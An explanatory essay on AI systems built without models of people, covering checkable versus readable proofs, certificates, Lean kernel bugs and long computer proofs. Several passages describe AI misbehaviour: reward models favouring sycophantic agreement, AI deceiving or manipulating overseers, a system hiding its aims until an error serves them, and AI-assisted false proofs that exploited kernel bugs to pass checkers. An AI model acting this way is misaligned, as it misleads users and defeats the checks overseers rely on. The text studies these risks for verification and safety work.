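# Checkable but incomprehensible outputs from restricted AI systems

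## AI systems built without models of people

A restricted AI is one that its developers train and use only within a narrow technical domain, such as formal logic or fluid mechanics, with little or no information about people. Several AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful systems this way, arguing that a system with no knowledge of human psychology would have trouble deceiving or manipulating anyone. Without that knowledge, the system may also produce a proof that a simple program can check step by step but no human can follow.

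### Restricted AI and human models

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a small, unusually pure example from mathematics, a theorem prover for propositional logic (the logic of "if", "not", "and" and "or"). The prover was given three axioms and one rule of inference, modus ponens (from X and "if X then Y", conclude Y), but no textbooks, worked proofs or library of known theorems. It works on a stack of formulas. At each step it either puts an axiom on the stack or applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. Whenever the stack holds exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem and the steps so far are its proof. The prover then trains on those steps, so even an attempt that misses its target yields training data.

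After each round, the algorithm selects general theorems that the prover still cannot reliably prove again and adds them to the moves available in the next round. Six rounds produced tens of thousands of theorems and a library of 38 lemmas (theorems used to prove other theorems). The researchers had kept 30 problems derived from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene out of training, and the discoveries covered nine of them. Poesia, Broman, Haber and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, had earlier trained a prover only on problems that it set itself, and that prover also improved at problems from Kleene's book. So provers working without human guidance can reach some of the theorems that people find worth proving, at least in elementary logic.

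*Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes two similar systems in natural science. Walrus, a fluid mechanics model, learned from data on 19 physical scenarios, and AION-1, an astronomy model, learned from images. Both were built for reasons other than safety. An earlier article from the foundation, *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025), describes the goal as making tools that scientists can use in their day-to-day research.

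A human model is any part of an AI system that represents or predicts how people think, judge, prefer or behave. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard last stage in training a chatbot, has one at its centre. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, so that differences in score predict the choices:

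$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. The formula predicts that raters will split evenly when the scores are equal, and that nearly all will prefer the higher-scoring answer when the gap is large. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot to favor answers with high scores.

A reward model's scores represent what raters like, which can differ from what is true. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which a user had signalled a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring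 one made agreement with the mistake more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A proof checker's verdicts don't depend on what raters like. If they favoured wrong proofs, Shapira and colleagues would call that a fault in the checker's specification, whereas a reward model that favours agreeable errors may accurately reflect its raters' preferences.

### The case for leaving people out

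*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) calls for more research on safe AI that does not use human models. It first distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge outcomes, such as approval or a quick look. A human model captures the judging procedure, and a system that optimizes hard against the model may satisfy the procedure without achieving what people want.

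Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons for caution about AI systems that model people. If a system knows nothing about what looks good to human auditors, a design that looks good to them is better evidence that the design is good. A bug in a system built around human values could make it pursue those values wrongly or, in the extreme case, pursue their opposite, while a bug in a puzzle solver would leave it with a goal less related to people. A good psychological model would help a faulty system hide its activity or manipulate its overseers. Outsiders could also try to coerce an AI that cares about human values by threatening what people value. Detailed modelling of people might create beings that can suffer, and mistreating them would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a program that predicts them is also more likely to contain unintended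 goal-directed parts, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought this increase was small.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The reward-model experiments show that the worry about approval applies to existing systems, but the worries about threats and mind crime are supported only by argument and concern machines far more capable than a logic prover.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a predecessor of this idea, an AI that may model minds only in ways its designers have approved but that understands material objects and technology extremely well. A commenter there objected that developers would be unlikely to give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also argued that if a system becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and it will probably cause harm in some other way. This second objection is a good reason not to treat the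 restriction as a cure. In their argument about bugs, Kumar and Garrabrant assume that the first powerful systems may well have flaws, and claim only that the worst outcomes are less likely if those systems know little about human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that the main difficulty with this approach is making it useful. Even if a system could prove any theorem or manufacture objects with atomic precision, it is unclear how to use it to reach a better future, because someone would have to turn what people want into well-specified tasks that make no reference to people. Written specifications tend to leave out things people care about, which is why many researchers would rather have the machine infer the intention. For some tasks, copying aspects of human thought may also be the best way to perform well.

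They also pointed to implicit human models, the information about people that a task can carry even when nobody puts it there on purpose. A transit system is for passengers, so a specification of a good one contains information about them, and even an abstract puzzle contains some about its designer. The prover of Ota and colleagues was given almost no such information, since it received only axioms (which logicians had chosen). A system for designing medicines would be given more.

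### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes internally, to make sure that its computations concern only those problems.

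The hope is that these systems will solve problems in protein folding and nanotechnology, bringing large economic gains and cures for major illnesses. Hubinger also hoped that the advantage from such technology could pay for heavy investment in making other, less restricted kinds of AI safe. A model without knowledge of people would also be far less able to trick its developers.

Hubinger doubted that the restriction would be enough by itself. The best possible solver of technical problems would probably develop intermediate goals that put it at odds with people, and a model that reasons only about its own domain could still create other models that reason beyond it. STEM AI also cannot help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because its safety depends on never reasoning about people. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without also speeding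 up work on controlling it.

Some of the strongest AI mathematics has since come from unrestricted systems. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models, with no special training for mathematics, had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. To build a restricted AI of comparable strength, developers must either train it on technical data alone or remove information about people from a general system's training data. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that filtering training data shows promise against complex dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons, but that developers can hardly be sure of catching all the relevant material in such large data sets. Information about people is much more widespread in human writing than information about weapons,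 so it would presumably be even harder to filter out.

### Answers that people can use

A restricted AI is of little use until its answers reach people, and people differ in what they can understand. As a small example, suppose someone asks a system whether 8,051 is prime.

The answer "no" is correct, but a person who receives only that answer must either redo the work to check it or take it on trust.

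An output is checkable if a trusted procedure, called the checker, can confirm it with far less computation or a far simpler method than finding it would require. For example, a system asked whether 8,051 is prime might answer "no, because 83 × 97 = 8,051", and the checker only has to multiply. The saving is slight for 8,051 but grows quickly with the size of the number. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra data that comes with an answer and lets the checker confirm it. The certificate doesn't include any explanation of how the system found 83 and 97.

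A third version is 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). This version is readable because a competent person can learn from it why the answer is right. That person can then factor 2,491 without help by noticing that it is 50² − 3². A wrong answer does not count as readable, however clear or persuasive it seems.

The readable version works only for someone who knows the rule for a difference of two squares. Its writer assumed the reader would know it, and a ten-year-old would need a different text. This is difficult for a restricted AI because choosing which steps to spell out seems to require facts about the audience, and a system that holds such facts has a human model. Training it on readers' ratings of clarity would bring back the reward model, along with the risk that the system learns to produce whatever feels clear.

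Knowledge of people does not guarantee readable output either. The model that produced the unit-distance proof had not been prevented from learning about people, but outside mathematicians still wrote a companion paper to explain the proof after checking it. OpenAI acknowledged that their work gives a much richer picture than the model's solution alone.

The logic prover supplies a case from the restricted side. One lemma in its library is

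$$(A \to (B \to C)) \to (D \to ((A \to B) \to (A \to C)))$$

where the arrow means "implies". The library stores each lemma with a complete proof, so checking it is routine. A logician will recognise one of the three axioms with an idle premise, D, pushed into the middle, and may wonder why anyone would keep it. Ota and colleagues concede that its usefulness is "not obvious at first glance". Yet when they supplied the library to OpenAI's language model GPT-5, that model used the lemma in proving A → (¬A → B) (from a statement and its negation, anything follows), a goal it had failed to reach without the library. This is a mild case, since a patient reader can work the formula out. But the prover's method for choosing lemmas looks at generality and at difficulty of proof, and nothing in it favours lemmas that people would find natural. Longer outputs from the same kind of search have no reason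 to be friendlier.

### Proof assistants

In mathematics the checker usually belongs to a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. One of them is Lean, a project that Lean's reference manual traces to Leonardo de Moura's work at Microsoft Research in 2013. A very small Lean proof looks like this:

```
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The part between the colon and the `:=` is the formal statement. Together with its definitions, it specifies exactly what the proof establishes. Lean builds the proof from what follows the `:=`, in this case by computing both sides and checking that they are the same.

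Most of Lean is machinery that makes proofs easier to write, and it can contain bugs. A small core called the kernel checks whatever this machinery produces. According to the Lean manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms", which are proofs with every detail filled in. A bug in the surrounding tools therefore does not make a false theorem pass. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to this part of Lean, gives trustworthiness as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate.

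The Lean kernel applies the same rules to a proof from a professor and to one from a restricted AI that has never processed a sentence of English. It can accept a proof that nobody is able to follow. It does not check what the formal statement means, which the Lean manual treats as a separate question from whether the theorem has a valid proof. Somebody still has to read the statement, because if a careless definition of "prime" includes the number 1, the kernel will accept valid proofs about the wrong numbers.

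A restricted AI and a proof assistant could together produce results that are beyond reasonable doubt but that no one understands. Can such a system produce readable results without a model of its readers, and what do people lose if it cannot? Are the results safe to use just because they have passed a proof check?

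## What makes an output checkable

Multiplying 83 by 97 and running a proof through Lean's kernel are two cases of the same arrangement, which a little notation makes exact. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the answer and $w$ for the certificate. A relation $R(x, y, w)$ specifies which certificates count as evidence for which answers. Outputs are checkable if $R$ meets these conditions:

- If $R(x, y, w)$ holds, then $y$ is a correct answer to $x$ (soundness).
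- Every correct answer $y$ has at least one certificate $w$ for which $R(x, y, w)$ holds (completeness).
- A checker can decide whether $R(x, y, w)$ holds with far less computation, or by a far simpler method, than finding $y$ and $w$ would take.

Alkassar and colleagues (2011) use the same scheme for programs that compute a function $f$. Their checker accepts $(x, y, w)$ exactly when $w$ is a valid witness that $y = f(x)$.

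A famous example is the number $2^{67} - 1$, which the French friar Marin Mersenne listed as prime in 1644. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it is not:

$$2^{67} - 1 = 147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Here $x$ is the question of whether the number is prime, $y$ is "no", and $w$ is the pair of factors. The checker multiplies them, which takes a few minutes by hand. According to the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, Cole said that finding the factors had taken "three years of Sundays".

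As with 8,051, the multiplication doesn't show how anyone found the factors. A reader who knows a little number theory can deduce that every prime factor of $2^{67} - 1$ must be one more than a multiple of 134, and 193,707,721 = 134 × 1,445,580 + 1. But more than a million smaller numbers have the same form, and the certificate doesn't show how to avoid trying them all. A reader would have to learn that from Cole's paper on his method.

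### Programs that certify their answers

A certifying algorithm is a program that produces a certificate with every answer. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn traces the idea to al-Khwarizmi's check on multiplication. He and Stefan Näher made it the design principle of LEDA, a large library of algorithms, in 1995. The term "certifying algorithm" dates from 2003, and in 2011 Mehlhorn published a long survey of the subject with Ross McConnell, Näher and Pascal Schweitzer.

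Another of Mehlhorn's early examples is the extended version of Euclid's algorithm for finding greatest common divisors. Given 84 and 30, it returns 6 together with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. Dividing shows that 6 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 1 × 84, which is 6.

Mehlhorn's main example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A graph is two-colourable (or bipartite) if each point can be coloured black or white so that every edge joins points of different colours. A conventional program outputs only yes or no, while a certifying program also outputs the colouring if the answer is yes and an odd cycle if it is no. An odd cycle is a closed loop with an odd number of edges, such as A–B–C–D–E–A. If A is black, B must be white, C black, D white and E black.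 But an edge joins E to A, which is also black, so no colouring works.

Finding the cycle takes only a small change to the usual program. The program starts at one point and colours the others by their distance from it, black for even and white for odd. If an edge joins two points of the same colour, the program traces a shortest path from each back towards the start until the two paths meet. The path lengths are both even or both odd, so the paths and the edge together form an odd cycle.

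Unlike Cole's factors, an odd cycle also explains the answer, because it shows where the colouring fails and why. But a user has to follow the argument about odd cycles only once, and can then accept an odd cycle from a graph with a million points without knowing anything else about the graph. The user understands the method of checking and can apply it to any number of answers that nobody studies individually.

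Alkassar and colleagues report that the LEDA library became much more reliable after its developers adopted certificates. The researchers then devised a way to prove formally that an individual answer is correct, and applied it to one of LEDA's more complex algorithms.

Some answers have no known short certificate. A valid three-colouring proves that a graph can be coloured with three colours. An odd cycle proves that a graph has no two-colouring, but nobody has found a similarly short proof that works for every graph with no three-colouring, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. A restricted AI might correctly conclude that a large graph has no three-colouring but be unable to offer any evidence shorter than the record of a huge search.

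### Freivalds' random test

Suppose a system multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$, and reports the product $C$. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ multiplications, and even for the fastest methods the number of steps grows faster than $n^2$. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes only about $n^2$ steps and needs no certificate. The checker picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and accepts if

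$$A(Br) = Cr$$

It computes $Br$ first and then multiplies $A$ by the result, so it never multiplies two matrices together.

For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50, not 51. If the checker picks $r = (0, 1)$, then $Br = (6, 8)$ and $A(Br) = (22, 50)$, but $Cr = (22, 51)$, so it rejects. It also rejects with $r = (1, 1)$. With $r = (1, 0)$ or $r = (0, 0)$, the wrong entry is multiplied by 0 and the checker accepts, so it misses the mistake half the time.

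At least half of all vectors $r$ expose a wrong product, whatever the error is. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has some nonzero entry $D_{ij}$, and row $i$ of $Dr$ equals $D_{ij} r_j$ plus terms that do not involve $r_j$. Whatever those other terms add up to, the total can be zero for at most one of the two values of $r_j$, so $Dr$ is nonzero for at least half of all vectors. A wrong product therefore passes $k$ independent rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. When $n$ is 1,000, those 20 rounds take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion multiplications for the schoolbook method.

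The bound holds for every wrong $C$, even one that an adversary designed, as long as the adversary cannot predict $r$. If a system could predict that the checker would always pick $(1, 0)$, it could put any values in the second column.

### Stronger and weaker grades of checking

Certificates are the best grade of evidence, because a correct checker with a sound relation never accepts a wrong answer and needs little computation. Exhaustive recomputation, or doing the whole calculation again, comes next. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876, long before Cole, that $2^{67} - 1$ is not prime, but his method did not produce any factors, so a sceptic could only repeat his long chain of arithmetic. Recomputation can be conclusive, though running the same program again repeats any bugs. It also takes as much work as the original calculation, so it does not make an output checkable in the sense defined above.

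Random tests rank third because they leave some chance of error, but this ranking often doesn't hold in practice. Forty rounds of Freivalds' test reduce the chance of accepting a wrong matrix product to less than one in a trillion. A programming mistake or hardware fault during a full recomputation could easily be more likely than that.

A track record is the weakest grade of check, though for many outputs there is nothing better. If people have confirmed 300 answers from a system and found no mistakes, a standard statistical rule puts its error rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This assumes that the next question resembles the first 300. But the record includes only answers people could confirm, and they need it most when they can't confirm an answer. A system with a hidden aim could also answer correctly until a mistake served that aim. Freivalds' bound avoids both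 problems because it applies to the specific matrix product being checked, regardless of who or what computed it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cole gave the reader the factors as well as the answer. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true but reveal nothing else.

Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon found one for three-colouring. A prover wants to show that a graph has a valid colouring without revealing it. In each round:

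1. The prover shuffles the names of the three colours at random and puts the colour of each point in its own locked box.
2. The checker picks one edge at random.
3. The prover opens the two boxes at its ends, and the checker accepts the round if they contain different colours.

If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one edge must fail. With $m$ edges, the checker finds a failing edge with probability at least $1/m$ per round, so a false claim passes $k$ rounds with probability at most $(1 - 1/m)^k$. For 1,000 edges and 20,000 rounds, this bound is about two in a billion.

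An honest prover reveals almost nothing. It reshuffles the colours every time, so the checker sees only two different colours in random order. The checker could have produced the same record alone by writing down two different random colours for each edge. Formally, a proof is zero knowledge if an efficient program with no access to the secret can generate records that look just like the real ones. In software, encryption replaces the locked boxes, so the guarantee also depends on the encryption being hard to break.

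The method applies to many problems besides colouring. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a computer can efficiently translate any question of the form "is there a certificate of at most this length?" into a question about colouring some graph. One such question is whether a formal statement has a Lean proof of at most a million symbols. An AI could therefore, in principle, convince a checker that a theorem has a proof without revealing any of it.

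Someone who has run all the rounds has very good reason to believe the theorem but cannot explain it or use its ideas elsewhere. That person also cannot convince a colleague by showing the record, because the colleague would know that anyone could have made it up. A person can therefore check that a theorem is true without any understanding of why. An unreadable proof from a restricted AI is a less extreme case, because it shows every step. Conversely, mathematicians understood Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes for more than two thousand years before any machine could check it.

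### What remains to be trusted

Anyone who relies on an accepted certificate still trusts the statement, the hardware and the checker. The statement may not mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. The hardware can also be faulty. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced errors in his calculations with prime numbers to a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip. Running the check on a different kind of machine guards against such faults.

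A checker can go wrong because its programmers left a condition out of $R$. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes such a fault in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The library accepted a certificate from the prover without checking that it belonged to the restricted set of numbers the mathematics requires. A dishonest prover could therefore forge a type of equation that cryptographers use, even though OpenVM's underlying proof system was sound. The researchers' AI auditor found the fault, people confirmed it, and OpenVM's developers fixed it.

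Trusting a proof assistant also requires trusting its logic. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is free of contradiction after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (infinities too large for ZFC to prove that they exist). Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove a closer match: the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of them. Few mathematicians worry about these axioms, so software bugs are the more practical concern.

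### Rechecking with a second kernel

The usual protection against such bugs goes back to the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who in the late 1960s began work on Automath, an early language for machine-checked proofs. The de Bruijn criterion requires a proof assistant to produce complete proofs that a small independent program can check. A sceptic can then write their own checker and ignore the rest of the software. Lean meets the criterion by exporting its proofs for other kernels to recheck. The main outside kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust.

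Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that stored proofs are a needless burden. He prefers an older design, due to Robin Milner, in which the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating theorems, so the software does not need to keep the proofs. He compares storing a proof to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He also objects that Lean builds complicated features into its kernel, whereas Isabelle derives the same features from a few simple axioms. For users who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been formally proved correct.

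### Kernel faults in 2026

A false proof prompted Paulson's essay. According to the Collatz conjecture, repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance, that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how the false proof passed both checkers. Lean's kernel has special code to handle nested inductive types, data types defined partly through other types (for example, a tree whose branches form a list of trees). In some cases this code discarded part of a definition before checking it. An attacker could put a malformed expression in the discarded part and derive a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Nanoda did check that part, but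 the older version had an unrelated bug that made it accept certain malformed expressions, including the one in the false proof.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. De Moura sees the episode as support for using a second kernel, since the false proof needed two different bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. That is fair, but the proof may not have combined the two bugs by chance. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug only a week earlier, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of that bug.

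Other faults came to light at about the same time. Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a bug that the developers had fixed on 22 July. It mattered less, because an attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026) describe:

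- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and chained those results together. Its equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so the answer to one question could depend on which questions had come before. Nanoda rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built on this fault.
- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as something else instead of rejecting it. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well.
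- On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make an internal counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime software were safe.

The developers fixed all three and added more checks. They also made Lean require a newer version of GMP, an outside library for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in older versions could cause wrong results.

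This record answers part of Paulson's objection. Nanoda rejected false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted, and de Moura lists several other kernel mistakes from July that Nanoda also caught. However, researchers found these cases by searching for them, not through routine rechecking. The faults do support Paulson's complaint about complicated kernels, since the Collatz trick depended on a built-in feature that Paulson would rather derive.

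A small kernel also doesn't protect users who bypass it. Lean's `native_decide` command settles some claims by running compiled code, so the user must also trust the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny false proof that exploited a fault in Lean's handling of text. Lean marked the proof as correct, although the kernel was not at fault.

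The longer-term remedy is a kernel with a proof of its own soundness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel. The proof still assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checks the proof, so the argument is partly circular. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, reasoning that two unrelated compilers are unlikely to share a bug. Since October, a single command has let users recheck a project with four additional kernels.

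Second kernels matter especially for restricted AI, because people may be unable to spot a trick by reading the proof. Lean's manual classes every AI-generated proof that people have not reviewed as potentially malicious and recommends the strictest checks for it. This is a precaution so far, as Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the mathematicians and programmers who rushed to check it used con-leche.

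The size of some formal proofs now makes checking them a problem even for machines. Con-leche can check the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. But Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and another recent project has over 50 million. De Moura says the current way of passing proofs to outside kernels does not scale to projects this large.

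## Proofs too long for any person to survey

Proofs became too long for human readers decades before they began to strain the machines that check them. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can go through all of it and see that it holds. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) quotes his view that only a structure that is easy to reproduce should be called a "proof", and that people must be able to tell for certain whether two proofs are the same.

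A person can survey a proof without understanding it. A patient student, for example, can confirm every line of a long calculation and still not know why the answer comes out as it does. Secco and Pereira also use the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each of its steps, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why steps of that kind would add up to a proof. Three famous computer proofs lack local surveyability, but they differ a good deal in how globally surveyable they are.

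### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough, as Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. The theorem is that four colours are enough for any map on a plane, if countries that share a border (not just a corner) must have different colours.

The proof starts by supposing that the theorem is false and taking a counterexample with as few countries as possible. Every map with fewer countries then has a four-colouring. A configuration is a small group of neighbouring countries, and it is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because any smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration that no smallest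 counterexample can contain.

Alfred Kempe found a simple unavoidable set in 1879. Suppose that exactly three countries meet at every corner, and count the area outside the map as a country. If $p_k$ is the number of countries with $k$ neighbours, Euler's formula for plane graphs gives

$$\sum_k (6-k)\,p_k = 12$$

Countries with six neighbours add nothing to this sum, and those with more reduce it. Since the sum is positive, some country must have two, three, four or five neighbours.

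A country with three neighbours is reducible. Erasing one of its borders merges it with a neighbour, and the new map is smaller and therefore has a four-colouring. When the border is restored, the three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves at least one for the country in the middle. If the country has only two neighbours, at least two colours are left.

With four neighbours, the difficult case is when they are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around the country. Kempe followed every chain of red and blue countries from the red neighbour. If these chains never reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along them turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the middle country. If they do reach it, they separate the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chains from the green neighbour frees green instead.

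Kempe's argument for five neighbours needed two swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that one can spoil the other. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken avoided this problem by replacing the lone five-neighbour country with a long list of larger configurations. They built the list by a method called discharging, in which they gave each country with $k$ neighbours a charge of $6-k$, making the total 12, and then moved charge between nearby countries according to fixed rules. Moving charge doesn't change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. A list of every arrangement that can leave a country positive is therefore unavoidable.

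A computer then tested whether each configuration was reducible. In the simplest form of the test, it went through every colouring of the ring of countries around the configuration and checked whether the colouring extended to the countries inside, either directly or after colour swaps like Kempe's. A ring of 14 countries, the largest that Appel and Haken allowed, has 199,291 essentially different colourings.

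Appel and Haken pruned their list of configurations over time, and accounts of its length differ. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives 1,936, *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) gives 1,834, and *Accepted proofs* (2023) gives 1,478. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader had to face: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

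Appel recalled that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over about the age of 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while younger ones could not believe 700 pages of hand calculations. The younger group had reason for doubt, because readers found mistakes in the part that Appel and Haken had checked by hand, the proof that their set was unavoidable. According to a contribution to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Ulrich Schmidt had by 1981 checked about 40 percent of 400 key pages and corrected 15 errors, and S. Saeki found another in 1984. Appel and Haken repaired all of them.

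In 1996 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a shorter proof that follows the same plan. It needs 633 configurations, and its discharging method has 32 rules, compared with 487 in Appel and Haken's. *Accepted proofs* estimates that a strong mathematician in the field could be satisfied within a day or two that the 32 rules cover every case. This makes the proof much more globally surveyable, but the computer still has to go through more than a billion maps. Thomas wrote that the theorem "is not yet fully understood".

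Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research then formalized this shorter proof, with the same 633 configurations, in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). The journal Science (2005) reported that about 19,000 lines of his script came from the published proof and another 19,000 were his own work. Gonthier found the billions of calculations easier than defining ideas that a graph theorist understands at a glance, such as "the next edge on the left".

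Some graph theorists remained doubtful. Bojan Mohar was not seriously worried about the computers, but said he could not confirm that Gonthier had translated the human proof correctly. But if Gonthier mistranslated a step and the kernel still accepted the result, he found a different valid proof. Only the formal statement and its definitions have to match what mathematicians mean by the theorem, and those take up a tiny part of the script.

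### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no packing of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of it, or about 74 percent. A packing contains infinitely many balls, so a proof has to bring the problem down to something finite. Thomas Hales did this in 1998 with Samuel Ferguson. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, describe a later version with the same outline:

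1. Cut space into cells in a way that fits the packing. This reduces the conjecture to a claim about the balls close to one central ball. If every ball has radius 1, and $V$ is the set of centres at distances between 2 and 2.52 from the middle, the claim is

$$\sum_{v \in V} f(\|v\|) \le 12, \qquad f(t) = \frac{2.52 - t}{0.52}$$

2. Suppose that some arrangement breaks this inequality. Hales showed that it would correspond to a "tame" plane graph, with one point for each ball and strict limits on its shape. There are finitely many such graphs, and a computer lists them all. The later version has 18,762.
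3. For each graph, write down the inequalities that the distances and angles would have to satisfy, and show that they have no solution.

A ball that touches the central one counts as 1 in the sum, and the count falls to 0 at a distance of 2.52. If all the balls touch the central one, the inequality implies that there are at most 12 of them. Hales needed to consider at most 15 balls at a time.

The last step uses a trick that Hales and colleagues explain with a small example. Suppose that $x + x^2 \le 3$ and $x \ge 2$. If we replace $x^2$ with $y$ and keep only the fact that $y \ge 4$, the conditions become linear: $x + y \le 3$, $x \ge 2$ and $y \ge 4$. Adding the last two gives $x + y \ge 6$, which contradicts the first. The instruction to add those two inequalities is a certificate. Ordinary software found similar certificates for 43,078 systems of linear inequalities. Nobody had to trust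 that software, because the proof assistant carried out the sums itself, which was all it had to do.

The proof also relies on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities in up to six variables. A computer proves these with interval arithmetic, which calculates bounds that hold over a whole range of values. Where the bounds are too loose to prove an inequality, the program cuts the range into smaller pieces and tries again.

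The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the paper to 12 referees. After four years they told the editor that they were "99 percent" certain it was correct, but could not vouch for the computer calculations. Jeffrey Lagarias, in an account quoted by Hales and colleagues, writes that the referees checked many assertions in detail, found them essentially correct every time, and became convinced that the approach was sound. They had checked only a sample of the proof's steps. The journal published the paper without complete certification, and the full proof did not appear until 2006.

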